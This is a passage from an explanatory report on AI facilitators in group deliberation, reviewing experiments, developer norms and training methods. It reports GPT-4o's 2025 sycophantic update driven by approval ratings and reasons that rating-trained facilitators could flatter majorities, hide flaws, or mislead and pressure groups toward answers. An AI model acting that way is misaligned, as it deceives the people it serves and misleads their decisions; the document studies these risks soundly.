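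The publisher's rigged facilitator is a harder case. It deceives the committee, and the school could lose its money and its music lessons, but a court might not consider that loss significant. The number of people affected counts towards significance, so rigging 1,000 committees would be more significant than rigging one. However, the Commission says the effect on individuals must be material in each case. A developer could therefore shift thousands of decisions slightly and stay within the law. The Commission also does not list being cheated of a fair discussion among the main harms.

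The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has applied since February 2025, but its enforcement rules only began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that no authority had announced any action under the ban a year after it took effect. The bans that the EU added in July 2026 concern child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

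A separate article requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Under this rule, the school committee would learn that its facilitator was an AI, but not necessarily who wrote the instructions.

### Which approach hides the most influence

Of the three approaches that go beyond seeking agreement, procedural neutrality is the most open to hidden influence. A neutral facilitator still chooses which proposal to repeat and whom to ask next, but it makes no claims that members could check, and the label "neutral" gives them a reason to be less watchful. Both facilitators in the larger charity study had strict instructions to be neutral, and members who saw the Global Fund for Women lose support would have had no argument from the facilitator to rebut.

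A facilitator that supplies counterevidence runs somewhat less risk of taking a side. It can still mislead through its choice of studies, and members can't see the ones it left out. But they can look up the studies it cites, or search for others and ask why they are missing.

Openly disagreeing may well change more votes than either, since people often follow an AI's advice, but members can see where the pressure is coming from. This only partly protects them, because a facilitator that admits one opinion may have others, and an organiser could have written the opinion it "admits" to. The facilitator also still has to write summaries, so it can influence the group in all the hidden ways a neutral facilitator can.

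The remedy is to give the facilitator less discretion, whichever approach it follows. It could list every member's position in that member's own words, in random order, and avoid averages, labels such as "urgent need" and proposals of its own. The committee's summary would be longer and duller, but it would show the quiet member's sentence about the nearby school alongside the four sentences about the 20% rise.

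## Who should voice an objection, to whom and when

The quiet member could tell the committee about the nearby school herself, or the facilitator could pass the fact on for her. Depending on who spoke, the other four might weigh the same words differently, and she might feel safer or more exposed afterwards. The facilitator therefore has to choose who voices an objection, when, and in front of whom, as well as its content.

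### When an AI speaks for a junior member

Lee and colleagues tested two ways for an AI to raise objections when one person in the group has little power. In their 2026 experiment, 96 Koreans formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The researchers assigned these roles at random and told juniors that their pay depended partly on the seniors' opinion of them, although everyone was ultimately paid the same. The groups decided whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured safe choices and the junior's favoured bold ones, so the junior was usually the only dissenter at the start.

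Each group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI posted a counterargument about every eight messages. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this.

| Juniors' answers (ratings from 1 to 7) | Without AI | Change with the AI's own counterarguments | Change when the AI also relayed objections |
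|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.57 | −0.01 | −1.40* |
| Feeling marginalised | 2.99 | −0.53* | +0.96* |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.05 | +1.17* | −0.63* |
| Influence on the group | 3.50 | +0.43 | −1.24* |
| Characters typed (a count) | 558 | −28 | +130* |

The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and asterisks mark changes with p < 0.05. Psychological safety means feeling free to disagree without suffering for it.

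When the AI made its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied and less marginalised, and some participants said the atmosphere became more open. Relaying the junior's objections was meant to protect the junior but made almost everything worse for them. Juniors did type more, but they sent no more messages, and the increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seniors' ratings of their own safety barely changed. About 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference.

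Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The smaller experiment that Lee and colleagues published in 2025 also found that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction, but its 12 groups are probably half of the 2026 groups, which would mean it isn't independent confirmation. The safety ratings for juniors with the AI have the same average (4.08) and spread in both papers, and some of the interview quotes match.

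### Why the relay backfired

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, expected juniors to feel safer if the AI relayed their arguments, because they wouldn't have to confront the majority themselves. But seniors often dismissed what the AI wrote. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. This harmed nobody in the group when the argument was the AI's own, but when it was relayed, the junior watched three people dismiss her idea and couldn't defend it without revealing that it was hers.

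Other features of the design may have contributed. Juniors had to follow the discussion while writing to the AI, then wait up to eight messages for their point to appear. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Juniors may also have taken the offer of a secret channel as a sign that speaking openly was dangerous, though the researchers didn't test this.

When the AI relays a member's objection, it can withhold the member's name without deceiving anyone, as long as the group knows this may happen. A secret ballot also hides how each person voted, and voters don't feel cheated. But presenting the objection as the AI's own is deceptive, because it gives the others a false belief about the source, which can affect their decision. Suppose a member of the school committee objects that a nearby school dropped the programme. Coming from a colleague who may know the school, the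 report carries some weight, but if it seems to come from the AI, members may reasonably suspect a mistake. They will also think the group is more united than it is.

The best defence of secrecy is that some organisations punish dissent, so a message marked "from a member" could start a search for the member who objected. This might justify hiding that member's identity, but the facilitator can do so and still announce beforehand that some of its points will come from members.

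Shen, McMahan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Say This for Me?*, tried an announced relay with 16 students in four groups. Everyone wore a headset that showed a virtual character at the table. A member could privately choose a point for the character to say aloud, and everyone knew that its points came from unnamed members. Eight of the 16 students used it to raise something they hadn't said themselves, compared with three who used an anonymous text board that way (p = 0.0625, just short of significance). Related discussion followed within 20 seconds on four of the 13 occasions when the character spoke, and the researchers saw nothing comparable after the six posts on the text board.

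Participants felt about equally safe with the character and the text board, but the experiment had no condition without either, so it can't show whether an announced relay avoids the harm Lee and colleagues found. One participant worried that someone else might take credit for a good idea. Another used the character to introduce a point and joined in once the group had taken it up, which may be the best use of a relay.

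Anonymity also gives weak protection in a small group. In *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups* (Agarwal et al., 2024), participants said that calling on an AI agent anonymously would help them dissent safely, but that others in a close-knit group could guess who had done it. A facilitator should warn the quiet member of this before she decides. It should also let her edit and approve the wording, as Lee and colleagues recommend after their own relay failed.

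### Before positions form, at first agreement or after the vote

The best evidence on timing concerns the period before a discussion begins. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* describes an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed police use of live facial recognition, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. For seven minutes beforehand, some people answered an AI's questions, some wrote alone about their opinions, and some watched an unrelated video. The AI asked what they believed, which of their beliefs were assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind.

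Groups that had reflected with the AI then had better discussions, as measured by an index that gives higher scores for justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and looking for common ground. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations over writing alone and 0.31 over the video, the latter equivalent to about 62% of the AI groups scoring above the median video group.

The gain came from the 303 groups whose members began on opposing sides (d = 0.38 compared with the video). In the 88 one-sided groups, the quality of discussion was similar whatever members had done beforehand. This is discouraging, because like-minded groups are the most likely to agree without examining the alternatives. The index measures how people argue, not whether they reach better conclusions. The same model, Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores could have favoured habits it had just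 encouraged. The researchers checked the scores against another model's and against human judgements of 108 messages, and considered them reliable.

Reflecting with the AI mostly made people change their minds sooner. Before the discussion, about 30% of them changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, but by the end opinions had moved about equally far in every condition. Writing alone left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did (d = 0.14). The private notes in the neutral facilitator's routine might also make positions more extreme, although they bring out facts too. The facilitator could reply to each note with a question or two instead of just collecting it.

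Early reflection can't target a particular mistake, because nobody yet knows what the group will conclude. At the first sign of agreement, the facilitator knows which conclusion to examine, and members haven't yet committed themselves by voting. Lee and colleagues suggest stepping in when a group converges quickly, repeats its agreement without new evidence or turns to its final decision. All of these can also happen when the group is right, though training may teach a model subtler rules. A sensible compromise is to wait until every member has given a reason. If the facilitator objects after only two members have spoken, it might silence the rest. If it waits until members have spent a long time praising each other's agreement, everybody has to back down in public to accept the objection.

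An objection raised after a vote has to overcome the group's commitment to its decision, and somebody may already have placed the order. If the facilitator had the same doubt an hour earlier, members will rightly ask why it waited. A late objection is easier to defend when new evidence has arrived or when the group has planned for one, as Finchwood Capital does with its memo on why a decision is wrong. None of these experiments compared the three moments, so the case for objecting at first agreement is untested.

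### Private invitations and public objections

In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (2022), Do, Kong and colleagues studied how a chatbot should encourage people who say little. They had 185 people in 42 online groups write a slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, the chatbot identified the member who had contributed least and sent an invitation to speak. The message either named that person or addressed everyone, and was either public or private, depending on the group. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person does nearly all the talking.

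| Chatbot's message | Inequality of contributions | Embarrassment (1 to 7) | Intrusiveness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, naming the person | 0.19 | 3.91 | 3.75 |
| Private, naming the person | 0.11 | 3.38 | 2.89 |
| Public, to everyone | 0.10 | 3.58 | 4.06 |
| Private, to everyone | 0.13 | 3.23 | 3.76 |
| General statement about balance | 0.15 | 4.12 | 4.34 |

Naming a quiet person in public worked worst. Some people answered because they felt they had to, then withdrew. A private invitation avoided this, though participants said it was easy to ignore. None of the messages improved the slogans, and the ranking is tentative because only seven groups received each kind of message.

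The chatbot also privately asked the most talkative member to bring in the quiet one. Participants found this less embarrassing (2.93) and less intrusive (2.86) than a public message naming the person, but it didn't make contributions significantly more equal, partly because some talkative members ignored the request. The advantage for the school committee is that the quiet member would hear from a colleague who wants her opinion.

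A facilitator that chooses whom to prompt by how much each person has typed will sometimes nudge someone who is thinking or has already made her point. *To Err is AI* (2023) found that when people had been prompted by mistake, a follow-up message to repair the error improved the discussion for them. A message such as "Sorry, you'd already answered that" would be enough.

These messages were invitations, so they are weak evidence about objections. An objection to the trial concerns everyone who relies on the trial, and raising it publicly lets any member answer and the rest hear the answer. Córdova and colleagues also found no clear gain in accuracy from private messages. The facilitator should therefore privately invite people to speak, but raise its own objections in public.

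### Questions, length and frequency

Lee and colleagues had their AI acknowledge the group's view and then ask a question, because earlier research suggested that questions make people think more critically than direct rebuttals do. They didn't compare the two. A question such as "How do you know the programme caused the rise?" is easier to accept than "You don't know that," but it is slightly dishonest if the facilitator already thinks the members don't know. The facilitator can avoid this by stating its doubt in one sentence and then asking something it can't answer, such as whether the trial had a comparison group that nobody has mentioned.

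*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project with Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, offers some evidence on tone. Participants read invented online quarrels, each followed by a facilitator's message. They preferred messages that acknowledged feelings, connected the two positions or asked people to take the other's perspective. They least liked messages about what other people do or what the community expects. A facilitator might therefore avoid telling the committee that "most schools run a proper trial first". But these findings may not apply to a committee that agrees too easily, because the participants were judging quarrels, and from outside.

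No experiment here tests the effect of post length alone, and how often the AI posts probably matters more. One senior in Lee and colleagues' experiment said he found the AI's counterarguments useful at first but increasingly ignored them. In their 2025 paper, Lee and colleagues outline a model, which they stress is untested, in which moderate challenge improves decisions and keeps people willing to use the AI, while too much overloads them and worsens the group's atmosphere.

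An objection may be ignored, but members may also defer to it too readily. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) describes pairs of people who worked with an AI agent that sat in on their discussion or waited at its edge. Even when the two people agreed, they often asked the agent to check their thinking, which gave it more opportunity to push its own agenda. If a facilitator rarely speaks, members may take its few objections as verdicts. Each member could write a short reply to the objection before the vote to reduce both risks. Lee and colleagues suggest replies as a remedy for being ignored, and having to give a reason may also help a member notice that she is merely deferring.

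### Do people accept an AI in this role?

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions in which either an AI or a human did jobs such as summarising arguments. People were less willing to take part when an AI did the job, and they expected a worse discussion. This "AI penalty" was modest, at about 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for expected quality, and people who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no penalty. Respondents were wary of AI summaries but rated AI fact-checking about the same as human fact-checking, so an AI facilitator that supplies a study may meet less resistance than one that sums up what everybody said.

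The respondents only read descriptions, and people seem to view AI facilitators less negatively once they have experienced one. In the experiment with invented quarrels, participants rated the same message as less warm and less competent when it had an AI label, but those who had been exposed to the AI facilitator were much less averse to it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites research in which people on Stanford's platform rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one on several measures, including whether the group considered opposing arguments.

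These findings are compatible because people who strongly dislike AI may never join a discussion that uses it. If the school announced an AI facilitator and the two most sceptical members stayed at home, the other three might get on well with it, but the committee would have lost the people most likely to catch its mistakes. A school should let members object to the facilitator before the meeting and be willing to go ahead without it.

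### A sequence for the school committee

Before the meeting, the facilitator writes to each member privately.

> What do you think of the reading programme at the moment? Which of your reasons do you know to be true, and which are you assuming? How might a sensible person disagree with you?

The facilitator follows up for a few minutes without giving an opinion. There is good evidence that this improves the quality of discussion in divided groups. There is no sign that it benefits like-minded groups, and its effect on decisions is unknown.

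At the start, it tells everyone how private messages work.

> If you'd rather not raise something yourself, you can send it to me. I'll show you my wording and post it only if you approve. The post will say it came from a member. There are only five of you, so the others may guess who sent it.

The support for an announced relay is one study of 16 people. Nobody has tested the preview or the label.

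When the quiet member has said little for a while, the facilitator invites her privately.

> Do you know anything about this programme that the others might not? It's fine if you don't.

In Do and colleagues' experiment, private invitations made participation more equal but did not improve decisions. If a member replies privately that a nearby school dropped the programme under discussion, the facilitator first encourages her to tell the group herself, since the others can then ask her questions. If she prefers that the facilitator pass it on, it posts, "A member says a nearby school dropped this programme. I don't know why."

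Once all five have given a reason and the group is leaning towards buying, it states its own doubt publicly.

> I don't think the trial shows the programme works, because I can't see a comparison group. Was there one? Before you vote, could each of you reply in a sentence, even if you think I'm wrong?

AI counterarguments made junior members more satisfied, but these counterarguments were routine challenges, not the AI's sincere opinion. The timing and the requested replies are untested.

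If the committee still votes to buy, the facilitator doesn't repeat the objection. It offers to set a date for comparing the pupils' progress with that of a similar school, and it reopens the question earlier only if new evidence emerges. No experiment described here tested a message sent after a vote.

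## What training teaches a facilitator to do when a group agrees

The school could copy this sequence into its facilitator's instructions, but the facilitator's behaviour would also depend on the model's earlier training. Developers write down how they want their models to behave, and during training they reward some responses more than others. If they write that a model should speak up but give higher rewards to responses that keep people happy, the model may learn to keep people happy instead.

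### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its norms in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by their source (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from the developer of a product, requests from users, and defaults that the context can override. If a school district built the committee's facilitator on an OpenAI model, the district would be the developer and the five members would be users.

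Several of OpenAI's rules apply when a group has misread a trial. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains that models should help people make their own best decisions. Models should not steer people to serve an agenda, but they should question assumptions and give critical feedback where appropriate. A rule that no developer or user can override requires models to apply the same standards in similar situations, so a facilitator that finds fault with the reading trial should criticise an equally weak trial of music lessons just as strongly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The committee's belief that the programme caused the whole 20% rise is an unsupported premise.

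Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says the constitution explains the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. In the January 2026 text, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to share relevant information by default, even when nobody has asked for it. A legitimate business reason from an operator (a company or person who builds a product on Claude) can outweigh this. Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and generally keep its opinions on divisive political questions to itself, as a judge or mediator would. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so even if people won't like it.

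Anthropic's honesty rules apply only to sincere statements, so they allow role-play. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi gives devil's advocacy as an example of what Anthropic calls "performative assertions".

Under these norms, a facilitator built on either company's model would point out the missing comparison group and let the members choose between reading and music. This is close to disclosed disagreement on questions of fact and to procedural neutrality on questions of value.

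### Where the rules conflict

Both companies wrote mainly with one person at a time in mind. Anthropic allows for several users in a conversation, and an operator can give them authority over different matters. OpenAI's October 2025 text ranks roles rather than people, so all five committee members have the same authority, and a later message overrides an earlier one if they conflict. That override makes sense for one person, who may have changed her mind. But in a meeting, the quiet member might ask the facilitator to check the trial, and a minute later a supporter might write, "Skip that and draft the order." Taken literally, the rule lets whoever wrote last decide. Neither text has a rule for users who agree with one another and are wrong.

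The district's instructions could also conflict with the members' interests, for example if it told the facilitator to discuss only how to introduce the programme. OpenAI's models should normally obey, but they should not quietly apply an instruction in a way that misleads users. In OpenAI's example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should mention that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. Similarly, if a member asks whether the trial is any good, the facilitator should say that it can't assess the trial here, so the committee knows to ask somebody else. Anthropic also wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why.

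These safeguards work only if a member asks, and a confident committee won't ask. OpenAI also makes an exception for instructions the developer has explicitly marked as confidential.

Keeping a confidence can also conflict with being honest with the rest of the group. If the quiet member has told the facilitator privately that a nearby school dropped the programme, the facilitator should keep this to itself under OpenAI's rules on private information. But the other four members are users too, and if one of them asks, "Has anyone heard of problems with this programme?", the facilitator can't honestly say no. It can decline to answer, which OpenAI prefers to lying, but a refusal would probably make everyone suspicious. The facilitator can avoid most of this difficulty by asking the quiet member beforehand what it may pass on.

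The music pupils get the least protection because they aren't users. OpenAI's fixed rules forbid helping with serious harm or breaking the law. Cutting violin lessons is neither, unless the money came from a gift restricted to music teaching. Even then, OpenAI tells its models to give legal information and leave definitive advice to a professional.

### When approval is the reward

Neither company claims that its models always follow these norms. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for training, not a description of how models behave today, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

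Training can teach a model to behave in ways its developer's rules discourage. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too inclined to tell people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged this. OpenAI withdrew the update. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

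That failure involved one user at a time. In a meeting, a model trained to please could learn to side with the majority, because doing so pleases more people. Suppose members rate the facilitator from 1 to 5. If it lets the committee vote, the four supporters give it 5 and the quiet member gives it 3, for an average of 4.6. If it objects to the trial, the supporters give it 3 and the quiet member gives it 5, for an average of 3.4. Training on ratings like these would teach the model to keep quiet, even if the developer didn't intend it to defer to majorities.

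Giving way to a majority isn't always sycophantic, though. In the earlier calculation, an AI that is right 80% of the time was still probably wrong when five independent members disagreed with it. Giving way is sycophantic when the model responds to pressure rather than evidence. The facilitator should drop its objection if a member explains that a second school served as a comparison, but keep it if four members repeat that scores went up, because it has learned nothing new.

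Developers could use pairs of conversations to train a model to respond differently to new evidence and to social pressure. In one, a member answers the model's objection with a new fact, and developers reward the model for changing its position. In the other, members only repeat themselves or get annoyed, and developers reward the model for politely keeping its position. Cheon's three small models did not resort to false balance after one exchange with a doubtful user, but a committee can keep up the pressure for an hour.

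### How GUIDE learned a rulebook

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a facilitator that learned from real groups. The method, GUIDE, builds a written rulebook that the underlying model (Gemini 3 Flash) uses whenever it decides whether to speak and what to say. GUIDE doesn't change the model itself.

The researchers collected 432 conversations from 144 groups of three. Each group debated a policy, negotiated how to divide up to $10, and tried to agree on which charity should receive $3. An AI facilitator took part in every conversation, using a prompt the researchers had carefully written for that task. They set aside 87 conversations for a final test and used the rest to develop the rulebook, which started empty. Each round of development had five steps.

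1. A language model read ten conversations, along with the participants' survey answers and the results, and drew lessons about what the facilitator had done well or badly.
2. A model acting as editor used the lessons to add, reword, merge or delete rules.
3. At selected moments in other conversations, the facilitator made one decision with the new rulebook and one with the previous version, listing the rules it relied on. A language model acting as judge chose the better decision without knowing which version had produced it.
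4. Another model read the judge's explanation and marked each listed rule as helpful, harmful or neutral. The program deleted rules with a poor record and rules that the facilitator had stopped using.
5. A model looked for recurring mistakes in the judged decisions and passed its lessons to the editor for the next round.

Thirty rounds produced 53 rules. The facilitator often relied on several at once, so assessing them one by one made a large difference. The program marked 27 of 38 rules as faulty when it counted a bad decision against every listed rule, but only five when it assessed each rule separately on the same evidence.

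The researchers also had to improve the judge, whose first version often disagreed with human raters (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That version also led the system to require the facilitator to speak each time a set number of messages had passed, a rule none of the raters had endorsed. The researchers collected 200 votes from 20 people on 50 decisions and used them to rewrite the judge's instructions, which raised kappa to 0.70. They appear to have measured this on the same 50 decisions, so the judge may agree with people less often on new ones.

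In the final test, the judge compared the learned rulebook with the expert prompts at 736 moments. The rulebook won 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Almost half of its outright wins involved rules about holding back, such as staying silent while people are answering each other quickly.

The researchers then tried the rulebook on 154 new groups.

| | Expert prompts | Learned rulebook |
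|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's messages per conversation | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Facilitator's words per conversation | 203 | 144 |
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort speaking up (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| "Made the group discussion more productive" (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.66 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Negotiated deals that left part of the money unclaimed | 2.3% | 8.7% |

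The facilitator sent 24.7% fewer messages, and groups reported less friction. The gain in comfort was tiny, and the difference in agreement on a charity could easily be due to chance. The two sets of groups were also in separate studies, without random assignment between them. People in the second study expected less from an AI facilitator before they used it, which explains most, but not all, of their lower productivity rating.

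### Why GUIDE lets quick agreement pass

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rulebook "sometimes accepts rapid consensus that the judge would still probe". Under one rule, the facilitator should not look for hidden disagreement when a group shows "rapid, uncoerced, and enthusiastic convergence on a single option", because people feel that doing so stirs up conflict. Under another, the facilitator should avoid playing devil's advocate while a group is bonding over shared views, and can ask about practical obstacles instead.

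Under other, conflicting rules, the facilitator should challenge unreasoned agreement early in a session and ask a member who gives in to the majority what her original reason was. Both sets of rules apply to a committee that is delighted with a trial it hasn't examined. The facilitator also can't tell from a transcript whether agreement is "uncoerced".

The judge is stricter. Under its instructions, a string of short agreements doesn't count as a discussion, and the facilitator should ask for reasons when most of the time remains. The lenient rule probably survived because the system could learn from its data when questioning a group's agreement annoyed people, but not when a group had agreed too soon. The researchers measured how people felt, how they rated the facilitator and whether they completed the task, so any annoyance showed up in the survey immediately. The charity and policy discussions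 had no right answer to check a group's conclusion against.

The rulebook's mixed guidance on quick agreement may partly come from the researchers' instructions to the model that drew the lessons. They told it that a facilitator should confirm a compromise as soon as someone concedes and should not make the group reconsider options it has rejected. They also told it that a facilitator should play devil's advocate when everyone agrees within two minutes without discussing trade-offs.

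The way rules are deleted also favours leniency when most agreements are sound. The program removes a rule for bad performance only if the rule has more harmful marks than helpful ones. Suppose that "let quick agreement stand" is helpful in eight meetings and harmful in two. The program keeps the rule, even if those two meetings are the only ones in which the group was wrong. The editor can add an exception, but only if somebody or something has recognised the two mistakes.

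A facilitator can reasonably let a group agree quickly on where to send $3. But the researchers wanted rules that would work in any discussion, so they told the editor to leave out details of the task. In a meeting about a school's music budget, a facilitator could then follow a lesson that people learned while giving away $3.

The negotiation was the only task where the researchers could check whether a group had made a mistake. In one conversation under the expert prompts, three people agreed to split $10 equally, and the facilitator pointed out that this was impossible in whole dollars. With the learned rulebook, 12 of 138 deals left money unclaimed, such as shares of a $10 pot that added up to $9, compared with 3 of 130 under the expert prompts. The rulebook told the facilitator to catch such errors, but the facilitator rarely did. The difference in error rates (p = 0.023) is not significant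 after correction for the number of outcomes tested, so it only hints that a quieter facilitator lets more mistakes through.

### What training could reward instead

The Habermas Machine's reward model gives higher scores to statements that members will probably endorse. In the earlier example of three drafts, a facilitator trained this way would help the committee buy the programme and have no reason to mention a flaw that nobody had noticed.

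Satisfaction is a worse reward, because members can give the facilitator low ratings for being right. People in the city experiment were pleased with their wrong choices, and participants in the charity experiment preferred having a facilitator that didn't increase agreement. A model trained on such ratings might not mention the trial and might instead praise the group for a productive meeting. Developers could improve the ratings by asking members again months later, once they know whether reading scores have risen, although few decisions produce such a clear result. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because a committee will switch off a facilitator it can't stand.

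For questions of fact, it would be better to reward correct answers. Developers could train a facilitator on hidden profiles and other tasks with known solutions, and reward it when the group reaches the right answer. This would encourage it to draw out the quiet member's fact and to question the 20% rise. But the facilitator could also earn the reward by working out the answer itself and talking the group into it, even if that meant misleading or pressuring people. Hiding the solution from the facilitator would not prevent this if it can infer the solution from the discussion, so developers would also have to penalise false statements and pressure.

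The choice of training tasks can also teach a facilitator to object too often. Researchers build most hidden-profile tasks so that the group's first preference is wrong. If early agreement is wrong in 90% of the training tasks, a facilitator that always objects will be right 90% of the time. But if it then works with real committees whose early agreements are sound 80% of the time, four out of five of its objections will be false alarms. The training tasks therefore need to include many groups that are right from the start.

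GUIDE's judge, for example, rewards good process by giving high marks for asking the right person a clear question at the right moment. A facilitator trained this way would ask for reasons when the committee agrees too quickly. It would be less likely to say that the reasons are bad, because the judge gives a message that criticises a position at most 3 out of 5 for content. The judge averages this with a mark for timing, so "I don't think the trial shows the programme works" could score at most 4 overall, while a neutral request for reasons could score 5.

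The judge's accuracy check is also narrow. It penalises messages that misdescribe the discussion but has no rule against false claims about the world, so a facilitator that invented a study of 60 schools might not be penalised. A process reward for content interventions would need a judge that can look up sources.

Finally, training could penalise false alarms. On its own, this penalty would teach the facilitator never to object, since silence can't be a false alarm. Developers have to penalise missed mistakes too, and the balance between the penalties sets how sure the facilitator must be before it speaks. If a missed mistake costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and the chance that the group is wrong is *p*, objecting is worthwhile when

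p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F / (F + M).

If an objection would prevent the mistake, and a missed mistake is four times as bad as a false alarm, the facilitator should object when the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If the two are equally bad, it should object only when the chance is above 50%. In the example with five independent members, the chance is 35%, so the facilitator would object only in the first case. Somebody therefore has to decide how bad it is to waste ten minutes of a committee's time compared with wasting a music budget, and the answer should depend on how large and reversible the decision is.

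For questions of fact, the most promising approach is to reward the facilitator for correct answers on a mixture of tasks, penalise both kinds of error, and use a process judge that checks sources. This would not help with value judgements, which have no correct answer to reward. For those, developers could reward the facilitator for making sure that members know the drawbacks of each choice, whichever one they choose.

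### A proposed rule for the five kinds of questionable conclusion

Different kinds of questionable conclusions need different responses, so the proposed rule below assigns a response to each kind. Nobody has tested this rule.

| The conclusion | What the facilitator does | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with something a member knows | Privately invites quiet members to contribute, then asks everyone for facts the others may not have | Passing on a private fact without permission |
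| Conflicts with evidence nobody in the group has | Reports the evidence, its source, how well it fits this group, and any good evidence on the other side | Searching for one side only |
| Rests on bad reasoning | States the flaw once, in front of everyone, and asks whether it has missed something | Treating a bad argument as proof that the conclusion is false |
| Harms outsiders or breaks the law | Says who would bear the cost and suggests asking them, or a qualified adviser, before the vote. Refuses to help with anything clearly illegal or seriously harmful | Claiming to know what absent people want |
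| Reflects a value judgement it doesn't share | Checks that members know what they are giving up, then helps them carry out their choice | Volunteering its own preference |

When several rows apply, the facilitator should start with the facts, because they may make the other rows unnecessary. If the quiet member explains that the nearby school dropped the programme after a large trial found no benefit, the committee may abandon the purchase without discussing the music pupils. If she says the school only ran out of money, the facilitator can move on to the missing comparison group.

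The rule's weak point is that the facilitator decides which row applies. A model biased towards music could present that bias as a concern about the trial. The facilitator could apply the earlier test of neutrality and check whether it would have done the same if the group had leaned the other way. But it may get the answer wrong, so developers would also need to compare its behaviour in real pairs of meetings where the groups lean in opposite directions.

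The facilitator should need stronger grounds for some responses than for others. Asking members for facts they haven't shared takes a minute and is worth doing even when a mistake is unlikely. Asking to postpone the vote should require much stronger grounds. If the school district wanted a neutral chair, it could stop the facilitator from introducing outside evidence and commenting on the group's reasoning, but the facilitator should tell members about these limits at the start. The district should not be able to switch off the facilitator's refusal to help with something clearly illegal.

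Because GUIDE's rules are in plain language, a developer could make part of this change by hand. The rule about enthusiastic agreement could say that, when the decision is costly or hard to reverse, the facilitator asks each member once for a reason and the evidence behind it. If the reasons are sound, the facilitator confirms the agreement and doesn't bring back options the group has rejected. If all four supporters cite the same 20% rise, it points this out and asks how the school measured the rise.

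## How to test a facilitator on sound and unsound agreement

A developer who rewrote GUIDE's rule about enthusiastic agreement would need to test the new rule both on groups that are wrong and on groups that are right, because a good facilitator questions the wrong groups and leaves most of the others alone. The main existing tests measure other things, such as how much a group agrees, how good a single message looks, or whether a model treats the political left and right alike.

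### Simulated negotiations

*ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators on simulated people. It used six training exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, in which several parties have to settle several issues. Claude Sonnet 4 played every party, working from a list of that party's preferred options.

Another model, GPT-4.1, read each conversation, inferred what every party thought about every issue, and scored how closely each pair agreed. The main measure was average agreement over the last ten turns minus average agreement over the first ten. The researchers compared conversations with no mediator, with a generic mediator, and with a "socially intelligent" mediator that looked for problems such as anger or misunderstanding.

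| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating (easy) | +18.7 | +20.1 | +22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict (easy) | +17.5 | +14.3 | +13.3 |
| No set style (medium) | +11.4 | +10.9 | +11.4 |
| Competing (hard) | +6.8 | +7.0 | +10.7 |

The figures are percentage points of agreement, each averaged over 30 conversations. The socially intelligent mediator helped competing parties most. When the parties avoided conflict, agreement rose less with either mediator than without one, which counts as a failure on this measure. But people who avoid conflict are likely to agree too soon, and a mediator that made them face a difficult issue may have helped them. The measure can't show whether a mediator helped in this way or failed, because the exercises involve preferences but have no right answer.

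GPT-4.1 also rated how well each of the mediator's messages dealt with the parties' problems. These ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with whether agreement then rose faster, and agreement often fell just after a highly rated message. The researchers suggest that stubborn parties rejected good advice, or that good mediation brought hidden disagreements into the open.

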